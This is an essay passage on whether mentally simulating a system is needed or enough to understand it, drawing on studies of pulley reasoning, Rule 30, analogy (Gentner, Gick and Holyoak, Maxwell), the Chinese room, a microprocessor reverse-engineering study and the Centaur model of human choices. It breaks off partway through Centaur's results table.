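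People seem to start from the pulled rope and work out how each part moves, one at a time. Their steps follow the order in which each part moves the next, but the real pulleys all turn at once. Whether this counts as emulation depends on whether the steps must match that causal order or what the machine does from moment to moment. Working through the parts in order is enough to tell which way a pulley will turn, but perhaps not whether two parts will get in each other's way.

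*Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning* (Hegarty and Sims, 1994) compared 16 students who scored high on a test of imagined paper folding with 17 who scored low. The students read statements about diagrams of two pulley systems. They made errors on 1% to 3% of the true statements about how the parts were arranged, but on 11% of the true statements about how the parts moved. The low scorers made more errors about motion, especially for parts far along the chain of moving parts, while the high scorers were fairly accurate throughout. Both groups appeared to work through the system piece by piece.

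In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty used a computer model to study why the later parts cause trouble. The model simulated a person working through a system of two pulleys, five sections of rope and a weight. With room for four items in working memory, it reached the weight. With room for three, it stopped at the fourth section of rope, because each part it took in made the others harder to keep in memory. Hegarty then added rules that cleared a part from memory once the model had worked out its motion and no longer needed it for later parts. With these rules, room for three items was enough to reach the weight.

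People can also store their results on paper. In another study, Hegarty and a colleague let some people write on the diagrams, for example by drawing an arrow on each part once they knew how it moved. Only about half did, but among people with low spatial ability, those who took notes made fewer errors than those who didn't.

Clearing memory works well for a row of gears, where each gear depends only on the one before. It works less well for the triangle of gears that jams, because a person still needs the first gear's direction when she reaches the third. The more connections a system has, the more she has to remember. Hegarty notes that people can't animate some machines one part at a time, and that success with these machines is particularly closely related to spatial ability.

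### Adding obstacles as the ball reaches them

If people simulate only the relevant objects, they need a way to find them without much computation. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people start with almost nothing and add an object only when the simulation is about to reach it, so they don't have to choose the objects in advance.

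One of their tasks resembles a pinball board without flippers. A ball hangs above a set of fixed obstacles, and people predict where it will land. At the start, the model's working memory contains only the ball and the floor. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Simulate.** The model moves the imagined ball a short way under gravity. It adds some randomness to the ball's starting position and to the way it bounces.
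2. **Look ahead.** It checks the real scene within a small circle around the imagined ball. The radius of the circle is about 4% of the width of the scene.
3. **Encode.** If there is an obstacle in the circle, the model adds it to memory, so that the ball can bounce off it.
4. **Forget.** The model drops obstacles at random, and the longer one has gone unused, the more likely it is to have gone.

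If a ball bounces off three of a board's ten obstacles on its way to the floor, the model might never represent the other seven. The model makes many such runs and combines the results.

Chen and colleagues compared the just-in-time model with an earlier one called Value-Guided Construal, which picks the set of objects that gives the best results for the fewest objects. Value-Guided Construal would leave out an obstacle that deflects the ball without changing where it lands. The just-in-time model would include that obstacle, because it can't determine in advance that the bounce won't matter.

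The researchers tested what people had represented by showing 220 of them an obstacle next to a copy in a slightly different position and asking which was in the right place. They also reanalysed earlier experiments in which people planned a route through a maze, including two in which walls were hidden until people moved the mouse over them.

| What the models had to predict | Correlation with just-in-time model | Correlation with rival model |
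|---|---|---|
| Which walls people remembered after planning a route | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Which hidden walls people uncovered (first experiment) | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Which hidden walls people uncovered (second experiment) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Which obstacles people remembered after predicting the ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same, with obstacles chosen to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The two models made similar predictions for the ordinary memory tests, so those tests barely distinguish them. For the last test, with 50 new people, the researchers built boards on which the models disagreed. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but made almost no difference to where it landed. Others would change where the ball landed, but it had only about an even chance of hitting them. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted with its settings unchanged.

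Where people look doesn't fully explain which obstacles they remember. In a further experiment, some obstacles were only painted on the background, so the ball passed straight through them. People remembered these less well than solid obstacles in the same places, mainly when they were near the start of the ball's path. The difference was small for obstacles further down.

The model suits tasks with one moving object, about as many as Balaban and Ullman's participants could handle. Chen and colleagues point out that their scenes stayed still and in full view, and that objects affected each other only when they were close. A person watching the sphere fall towards its hole in the grass could miss the cannonball, because it starts outside the area she is checking. If she can no longer see the scene, she has nothing to check. The researchers suggest that people might search an imagined scene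 in a similar way, but they didn't test this.

### Does anyone know how a zip works?

People who simulate only the parts of a device they need, when they need them, may overestimate how much of it they could simulate from start to finish. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

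People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general tendency to overrate oneself can't fully explain the illusion. But someone who understands a device and can't put that understanding into words might also lower her rating after writing a poor explanation.

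*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works may only want to know how to connect her phone to it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know what they could easily look up. The device itself might be one such source of information. A person holding a zip can move the slider and see which teeth it touches next, much as the just-in-time model checks the board. She may correctly sense that she could work out the mechanism this way, but mistake this for already having it in her head.

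### Two rules and one black cell

A person who can't explain a zip is missing information about its parts, but there are some systems whose behaviour she can't predict even with complete information. The clearest examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who has studied them since the 1980s, describes one called Rule 30 in Pioneer Works' *Picture This*. It starts with a single black cell in the middle of a row of white cells. Each new row goes below the last, and the colour of each cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours.

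Rule 90 works the same way but is simpler. A cell is black if exactly one of the two neighbours in the row above was black. Under Rule 30, a cell is black in two cases. Either the left neighbour was black and the other two cells were white, or the left neighbour was white and at least one of the others was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first few rows are:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
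|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. It adds the two neighbours and records only whether the sum is odd. Pascal's triangle grows by the same kind of addition, since each number in it is the sum of the two above. The black cells are therefore the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, with a white cell in each gap between neighbouring numbers. The numbers in the triangle are called binomial coefficients, so the cell x places to the right of the centre at step n is black exactly when n + x is even and

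C(n, (n + x) / 2) = 1 (modulo 2)

which means that the binomial coefficient is odd. There is no need to calculate the coefficient itself, which may be enormous. C(n, k) is odd whenever, in binary, k has a 1 only in places where n has a 1. Take the cell 40 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000, for which k is 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Both of the 1s in 520 line up with 1s in 1,000, so the cell is black. That takes a minute on paper, whereas filling in every row down to that one would mean working out about a million cells.

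No such general formula is known for Rule 30. To find the centre cell at step 1,000, a person would have to fill in about half a million cells, even if she skipped those too far away to affect it. At one cell a second, without mistakes or sleep, this would take nearly six days. She couldn't do it in her head. The row at step 3 already has seven cells, and Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, puts the limit of working memory at five to seven items. He thinks this limit is one reason people can't run computer code in their heads.

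### What is proved about Rule 30

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run its rules step by step. He believes Rule 30 is such a system, but the evidence comes mostly from running it. His *A New Kind of Science* reports that the centre column does not settle into a repeating pattern of colours in the first million steps. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the first billion cells of that column include 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white.

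Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no pair of columns in the pattern can ever repeat. But there are regularities near the edges. From step 2 onwards, the rule makes the fourth cell from the left in the table alternate between white and black forever. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, explains that every diagonal parallel to the left edge eventually repeats, and proves Wolfram's earlier observation about how the length of the repeating pattern doubles. Anyone who only wants to know about a cell near the left edge can therefore skip most of the computation.

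The centre column is harder. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about it. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists them: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether the two colours are equally common on average, and whether finding the nth cell takes work that grows at least in proportion to n.

Only the third question is directly about shortcuts. Under Rule 90, the work grows with the number of digits in n, so going from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 only doubles it. If the answer for Rule 30 is yes, the centre column has no shortcut as good as that. A method much faster than running every step could still exist, because filling in all the cells takes work that grows with the square of n.

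Wolfram holds that the world is full of computational irreducibility, but a proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut would not show that the weather or the brain has none. He also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, where a simpler description lets people predict the result without working through every step, and he thinks science progresses by finding them. The left edge of Rule 30 is a good example, and so, presumably, is the relation between the temperature and pressure of a gas.

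### Knowing the rules and having to run them

A person can know how Rule 30 works without knowing what it will do. Once she has learned the rule, she has nothing more to learn about the mechanism. She can explain why any cell is black by pointing to the three cells above it, and she can tell which of the three to recolour to change it. But she can't say what colour the centre cell will be at step 1,000 until she or someone else has computed it.

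The centre column of Rule 30 is the best case so far for the necessity claim about prediction. People can predict what a plane or a row of gears will do without running the steps, but if Wolfram is right, they can't predict this column that way. Even so, the claim holds here only if it counts emulation outside the person's head. After a few rows a person needs paper, and after a few hundred she needs a computer. She then learns the colour by reading it off the screen, as she would read the temperature off a good thermometer.

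## What does analogy add when a system is unfamiliar?

Someone who wants to run Rule 30 can look up the rule. With most unfamiliar systems, people don't know the steps, so they have nothing to run. They often reason by analogy instead, carrying over relations from a system they know better. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, quote a person who explained that a lamp, once plugged in, draws on "a pool of electricity" that flows along the cord, which is narrow and contained like a river.

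### Which facts carry over

People can use flowing water to understand electricity even though electricity isn't wet. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) sets out an influential theory of why some facts carry over in an analogy and others don't. Gentner divides what a person knows about a system into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute is a fact about one object, such as that the sun is yellow. A relation holds between two or more objects, as when a planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation links other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve.

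When someone hears that an atom is like the solar system, she pairs the objects by their roles, the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. She then drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations, so she infers that electrons revolve around the nucleus but not that the nucleus is yellow. She also prefers relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but she carries over only the difference in mass, because it is connected to attraction and motion and the difference in temperature is not. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it.

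Another of Gentner's examples is "heat is like water", which someone might use to explain how a warm house loses heat in winter. The listener may know that a vessel of water can have a lid, and that water flows out if someone punctures the vessel. The second fact contains a causal link, so the theory predicts that she will carry it over and conclude that heat escapes through gaps in the house. These rules depend only on how her knowledge fits together, not on its subject. She can therefore learn something new from an analogy, but it can also mislead her, so she still has to find out whether the inferences are true.

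Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, objects that the theory leaves out the reasoner's goals. Someone deciding whether to insulate her roof might find the fact about the lid more useful than the one about the puncture. Gentner and her colleagues reply that people can understand an analogy they hear or read even when they have no goal. Both points seem right. Systematicity explains how people understand an analogy they are given, but someone solving a problem also has to choose which connected system to carry over.

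### From water pipes to electric current

The flow of electricity is analogous to the flow of water. Current is the amount of charge that passes a point each second, voltage is the electrical pressure that drives it, and a resistor makes it harder for current to flow.

| Water system | Electric circuit |
|---|---|
| Pipe | Wire |
| Reservoir or pump | Battery |
| Narrow section of pipe | Resistor |
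| Pressure difference | Voltage |
| Rate of flow | Current |
| Narrowness | Resistance |
| Pipes connect the reservoir to the narrow section | Wires connect the battery to the resistor |
| More pressure produces more flow | More voltage produces more current |
| A narrower section reduces the flow | More resistance reduces the current |

The last two rows together give a rough version of Ohm's law, which says that the current I equals the voltage V divided by the resistance R:

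I = V / R

The analogy also separates voltage from current. Gentner and Gentner found that beginners often merge the two into a single idea of electrical strength.

Some people picture current as a moving crowd instead. The battery is whatever makes the people push forward, and a resistor is a narrow gate. This crowd also moves faster if it pushes harder and more slowly if the gate is narrower, so the two pictures give the same answers for one battery and one resistor. Their answers differ when there are two batteries or two resistors, placed in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). Suppose each battery supplies 6 volts and each resistor has a resistance of 3 ohms.

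| Circuit | Current by Ohm's law | What people tend to infer from water | What people tend to infer from a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 6 / 3 = 2 amperes | | |
| Two batteries in series | 12 / 3 = 4 amperes | More current (right) | More current (right) |
| Two batteries in parallel | 6 / 3 = 2 amperes | The same current (right) | No clear answer |
| Two resistors in series | 6 / 6 = 1 ampere | Less current (right) | Less current (right) |
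| Two resistors in parallel | 6 / 3 + 6 / 3 = 4 amperes | Less current (wrong) | More current (right) |

Comparing electricity to water helps people reason about batteries because water pressure depends on height. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the height and so doubles the flow. Two reservoirs side by side have the same height as one, so the flow stays the same but lasts longer. It is hard to find anything in a crowd that behaves like this. But comparing electricity to a moving crowd makes parallel resistors easy to understand, since twice as many people can get through two gates side by side as through one. People who use the water analogy tend to see two narrow pipes as two obstacles and forget that each is also a way through, so they expect less flow however the pipes are arranged. In fact, more water passes through two narrow pipes side by side than through one.

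Gentner and Gentner asked 36 high school and college students who knew little physics to compare the current in each of the four combinations with the current in the simple circuit. The students then described how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured flowing water and also understood how reservoirs behave, and eight had consistently pictured moving objects. As expected, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. This suggests that the students were reasoning with the analogies and not just borrowing words such as "flow". However, the groups were small, the result was barely statistically significant, and the students described their pictures only after answering.

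A transcript from another session gives a more vivid example, though from only one person. This person thought of water and said that parallel resistors would reduce the current. The experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead. The person imagined an arena with two gates, saw that twice as many people could get through, and changed the answer.

In a second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the analogies to 18 students. Some learned about reservoirs, some about pumps, and some about a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. In 93% of their answers about parallel resistors, the mouse group said the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups. This test is lenient because the correct answer is that the current is larger. The mouse group also did better on a stricter test, but that difference could have been due to chance.

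The students who had learned about reservoirs should have been best at parallel batteries, but they weren't. They turned out not to understand reservoirs. When the researchers asked them about the flow of water, only 35% of their answers were right. In later interviews, people often said that water flows strongly near its source and weakens along the pipe, and they made the corresponding mistake about current. Structure-mapping theory can easily explain this, since these people carried false beliefs about water over to electricity.

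### The general and the tumour

The students in Gentner and Gentner's experiments either already had an analogy or received one from the experimenters. Outside the laboratory, people often have to notice for themselves that something they know is relevant.

Gick and Holyoak studied this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) with a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and doctors can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way to it. Weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet.

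Before they saw this problem, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so they all arrive at the same time.

| What participants did first | Told that a story might help? | Number of people | Found the solution |
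|---|---|---|---|
| Read no story | – | 50 | 8% |
| Read the fortress story | Yes | 47 | 76% |
| Read a story about a military parade | Yes | 45 | 49% |
| Memorised the fortress story and two others | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Memorised the fortress story and two others | No | 15 | 20% |
| Memorised only the fortress story | No | 17 | 41% |

In the parade story, the general also sends small groups down different roads, but his goal is to let the whole country see his parade. The solution is almost the same, but the problem is different, and the story helped less. This fits Gentner's view that people use the connections between relations rather than simply copying an action.

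The low success rates without a hint are more surprising. Participants who memorised three stories remembered the fortress story equally well whether or not they later received a hint. Telling them that one of the stories might help, without telling them which one or how, raised the success rate from 20% to 92%. Even the 20% may overstate how many people used the story without a hint, since two of the three who succeeded said they hadn't considered using the stories. Another 20 people worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before memorising the fortress story, and only 35% of them solved it when they returned to it without a hint. Pedone (2001) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments by reporting that about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% with a story and no hint, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

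People therefore seem much better at using an analogy than at noticing one. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, links this to earlier findings that people are reminded of things that look similar, whether or not they work the same way. For example, a tumour reminds people of hospitals rather than fortresses. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) likewise report that people transfer solutions much less often between topics that differ on the surface.

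Gentner notes that other researchers later disputed these generalizations. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people puzzles and later showed them analogous material without saying that it was relevant, and the participants solved more of the puzzles after seeing it. Nersessian adds that people appear to find analogies fairly easily in their own work, where they draw on subjects they know well rather than on a story they have just read. But a researcher who watches scientists at work can count only the analogies the scientists make, so nobody knows how many useful ones they miss.

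One remedy may be to learn the general principle. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people would transfer a solution more easily once they had formed a general schema from concrete cases, which here would be something like "split the force and let it converge on the target". Nersessian cites evidence that people retrieve an analogy more often after solving several problems of the same kind. Gentner describes a man trying to understand how water flows through a narrowing pipe. He compared it first with water in a hose, then with trains changing speed and balls hitting walls, and finally stated the general law that water speeds up and loses pressure where a pipe narrows. After that he presumably didn't need the comparisons, just as people stop imagining gears once they have found the odd-even rule.

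### Maxwell's wheels

Scientists at the frontier of research may have no familiar system that works like the one they are studying. Nersessian argues that they then build a model by combining what they know about the new problem with pieces of several familiar things. One of her examples is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1861 and 1862 tried to explain electricity and magnetism by a medium that fills space.

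Maxwell imagined that a magnetic field consists of tiny vortices, all spinning in the same direction. Where two neighbours touch, their surfaces would move in opposite directions and rub against each other. Engineers face the same problem when two gears must turn the same way, and they solve it by putting an idle wheel between them. Maxwell therefore put a layer of small wheels between the vortices. He proposed that an electric current flows when these wheels travel from place to place. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, describes Maxwell's drawing of this mechanism as a picture of an analogical model, accompanied by his instructions for simulating it correctly in thought.

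The instructions are roughly to imagine a current starting in one layer of wheels, which move from left to right. They turn the row of vortices above them anticlockwise, and the tops of these vortices drag the undersides of the next layer of wheels to the left. The vortices above that layer are still at rest, so its wheels roll left, which is a current in the opposite direction. Electrical resistance slows their progress, and they begin to turn the upper vortices. Once these spin as fast as the lower ones, the wheels only turn on the spot and the second current stops. Michael Faraday had observed this effect thirty years earlier, when he switched on a current in one wire and a brief current ran the opposite way in another wire nearby.

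Maxwell then made the vortices elastic. In an insulator the wheels can't travel freely, but an electric force can push them slightly out of place, which squeezes the vortices. While the force is changing, the wheels move a little, and this movement is a kind of current too. Maxwell therefore added a term to the law that relates currents to magnetism, so that it reads

total current = current through conductors + rate of change of displacement

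An elastic medium can also carry waves. Maxwell calculated their speed from electrical measurements, found that it was within 2% of the measured speed of light, and concluded that light is a wave in the same medium.

In 1865 Maxwell published the theory again without the vortices and wheels. He had never claimed that the wheels existed, though he thought at one point that the vortices might, according to CogSci Summaries' notes on Nersessian's work. Experiments confirmed the waves in 1887. Physicists have since given up the medium as well, but they still use the equations.

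In *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, Nappo (2021) explains that Maxwell liked to work this way because an analogy gave him a clear physical idea at each step of the mathematics without committing him to rash assumptions about hidden causes. But Maxwell had said in an earlier paper that such analogies only arrange results that experiments have already proved, so Nappo asks how he could rely on the vortices to defend a new law. The most plausible answer may be that the vortices gave him a reason to try the new term, though only experiments could justify believing it.

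The notes on Nersessian's work also list the claim that Maxwell needed the imaginary model to create his theory. That is difficult to test because we can't know what he would have done without it. But understanding the theory doesn't require the model. Physics students today learn the extra term from the fact that charge can't appear or disappear, and few of them hear of the idle wheels.

### A process to run, or only a relation

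Maxwell's analogy gave him a process to run, and Collins and Gentner think many analogies do the same. They suggest that people learn from an analogy how the parts of a new system interact, which lets them build a mental model and run it to make predictions. The person who imagined an arena with two gates seems to have done this.

Other analogies carry over a relation without any simulation. One of Gentner's examples is that 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4. Anyone who sees that 6 is twice 3 can work out which number goes with 2, with no process to imagine. Similarly, someone who has matched pressure with voltage can conclude that a stronger battery produces more current without picturing any water. Gentner and Gentner's experiments show that people's answers depend on their analogy, but they don't show whether people simulated water and crowds or applied rules about them.

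Even when a person using an analogy runs a mental simulation, she simulates the familiar system. This emulates the unfamiliar one only if the steps correspond, and they may correspond for some questions and not for others. Suppose someone pictures an electric circuit as a crowd that sets off from the battery when the switch is closed. The crowd emulates the circuit if the question is how much current flows, and it correctly shows how the current divides between two gates. It doesn't emulate the circuit if the question is how soon the lamp lights. The first runners would take some time to reach the lamp, whereas a real lamp lights almost at once because the wire is already full of electrons, which all start moving practically together.

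Maxwell's simulation gave the right results because its steps corresponded to the real system at the level of currents and magnetic forces. The match did not extend to finer detail, since the wheels he imagined do not exist.

### Is analogy the core of thought?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander think all thought depends on analogy, not just thought about unfamiliar systems. In a passage from their 2013 book, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Hofstadter* (2013), they argue that thought requires concepts and concepts require analogies. On their view, a child who sees a new kind of dog and calls it a dog has made an analogy between this animal and the dogs she remembers. Hofstadter's research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, draws no sharp line between the memory of one situation and a concept, which it regards as a blurred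 memory of many situations. Hofstadter therefore dislikes the phrase "analogical reasoning", which makes analogy sound like a special technique for solving problems.

Gentner uses the word "analogy" more narrowly than Hofstadter does. She would call a new dog literally similar to other dogs, because it shares both their attributes and their relations, while an analogy shares mainly relations. But she treats this difference as a matter of degree, and Gentner and Markman argue in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (1997) that people make both kinds of comparison by the same process. So she and Hofstadter disagree more about which part of the process needs explaining than about whether everyday comparisons resemble analogies.

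Hofstadter complains that many theories of analogy start from a short list of facts a researcher has already chosen, when the difficult part is seeing which facts matter. The electricity study gives him some support. The right answer about parallel resistors follows almost immediately from thinking of a resistor as a gate, and the wrong answer follows just as readily from thinking of it as an obstacle. Structure mapping explains what follows from each description, but not why a person chooses one over the other.

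If analogy is defined broadly enough to include recognising a dog, then nobody understands an unfamiliar system without it. But this is no longer a claim about using water to understand circuits. Analogy in that narrower sense isn't necessary, because a student can learn Ohm's law as a formula and calculate the current in all four circuits without ever thinking of a pipe. The broad definition also groups recognising dogs, which people do effortlessly, with connecting the tumour to the fortress, which they mostly fail to do. Hofstadter could answer that the process is the same and only the distance differs. That may be true, but he would still have to explain why distance matters so much.

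### How an analogy fails

An analogy fails when a relation carried over from the familiar system does not hold in the new one. For example, cutting a water pipe makes the water pour out, but cutting a wire stops the current. An analogy can also fail because someone misunderstands the familiar system, like the students who misunderstood reservoirs.

A third possibility is that an object's role changes partway through. The general's army corresponds to the doctor's rays in nearly every respect, but Gick and Holyoak point out that the mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the healthy tissue. Someone who took the match literally might worry about the safety of the ray machine. The mismatch did little harm, because the participants needed only the more abstract point that a direct attack was impossible.

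Analogy can carry over poor solutions as well as good ones. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 participants had to suggest their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, ten went on to suggest spreading the radiation out over time. Only three of the other 21 did so. This would not work in Duncker's problem, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Participants had to write down every idea that occurred to them, so those who suggested it may not have thought it would work.

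A person can detect some of these failures by reasoning alone. She can check whether each object keeps the same counterpart throughout, and whether anything important lacks a counterpart, as the battery does in the crowd analogy. She can also try a second analogy. If she infers from the water analogy that parallel resistors reduce the current and from the crowd analogy that they increase it, at least one of her inferences is wrong.

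But an analogy can pass all these tests and still be false. Systematicity favours relations that fit together well, and Maxwell's vortices fitted together very well. People who believe that flowing water weakens along a pipe and current weakens along a wire will find that the two systems match perfectly. To discover the mistake, they need a fact about the circuit that doesn't come from the analogy, such as meter readings at two points along the wire. The less people know about a system, the fewer such facts they have, and the more likely they are to depend on the analogy.

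## Is running a process enough to understand it?

The sufficiency claim is that emulating a system is enough to understand it. The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against this kind of claim in 1980. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. Nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He carries out every step of a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers.

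Searle rejected the view that a computer understands language if it runs the right program. He argued that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. The most common answer, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some critics replied that his brain would be running a second mind, which understands Chinese but doesn't share that understanding with the first.

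Searle and defenders of the systems reply agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese. Their dispute therefore doesn't affect the claim that running a process is enough to understand it, because that claim is about the person running the process.

The man might not be emulating anyone, since the rules could produce a Chinese speaker's answers without following her steps. Searle also considered a version in which the man's steps match hers at the level of neurons. He opens and shuts valves in a huge network of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse in her brain. He still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone asks her to lunch, he can predict every stroke of her written reply, but he can't say whether she accepted, why, or what might change her mind.

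Nadia, who worked out that her friend would miss the last train, also went through steps like those of the person she wanted to understand. But she did it by thinking about trains and walking times, so each step gave her a reason for the next, whereas the man in the room has only shapes to work with. When people simulate one another's reasoning, the claim that running a process is enough to understand it is plausible largely because they already know what the reasoning is about.

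### Donkey Kong on a simulated chip

Engineers understand microprocessors, so a chip can be used to check how much understanding a complete emulation provides. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, connect to each other. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three "behaviours" of the chip, though they only started the games and didn't play them.

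An engineer would explain that the chip repeats a cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this explanation their methods would recover.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
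|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | Physically there is only one type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed to start | These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that are not specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightnesses | The examples that the researchers picked out have no direct role in setting brightness |
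| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Some true influences between regions | The method also missed a real influence |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

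The second method's results are the easiest to misread. Suppose the chip has to add 6 and 3, which are 110 and 011 in binary. Starting from the right, 0 + 1 gives 1. In the middle column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. The left column is then 1 + 0 + 1, which gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 1001, or 9. If a broken transistor loses the carry from the middle column, the answer is 101, or 5. The same fault doesn't affect 4 + 1, which has nothing to carry. A game that never needs that carry would start normally, and a researcher might conclude that the transistor belonged to another game. Someone who knows that the transistor passes on the carry can predict which sums will go wrong in any program.

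*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already made a similar point. In it, an imaginary neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with faulty displays all have damage to the video card. She is right that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card works.

Jonas and Kording concluded that standard methods of analysis may not let researchers understand the brain, however much data they collect. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation on different occasions, and it has far more redundancy than a chip. Jonas and Kording had acknowledged such differences, but they argued that many of them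 should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one kind of part, no randomness and far fewer modules. This seems a fair answer, since redundancy, for example, would make it even harder to learn what a neuron does by disabling it.

A better objection is that Jonas and Kording gave their methods a hard task. They studied the chip as it started up each of three games, which involves many computations at once, whereas neuroscientists try to design experiments that isolate one. They acknowledge that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They also say that knowing chips contain adders would have helped, because they could then have looked for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) identifies the main fault as this lack of a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. *A Minimal Intervention Definition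 of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) instead calls for a formal definition of success, and warns that a copy that preserves only inputs and outputs leaves out how the circuit computes.

The study counts against the claim that running a process is enough to understand it. With enough patience, a person could run the simulation by hand, switching each transistor on or off according to the voltages around it. She would be emulating the chip in more detail than an engineer does when thinking about it, but she might still not realize that it can add. Engineers do understand the chip, so the study doesn't show that it is beyond understanding.

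### Ten million choices

Researchers can also try to predict people's behavior using a system whose steps may be nothing like a person's. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. They then trained it further on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices. This training scored the model only on how well it predicted the human choices, not the experimenters' instructions.

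To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored it by the probability p that it had given to each choice a person actually made:

score = −(average of ln p)

Lower scores are better. A model that gave each option in a two-way choice a 50% chance would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, which means it typically gave the choice the person made a probability of about 64%. The specialised models psychologists had developed for particular tasks scored 0.56, or about 57%. Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment, and also on several kinds of material that were missing from its training.

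| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options, where the training data had two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
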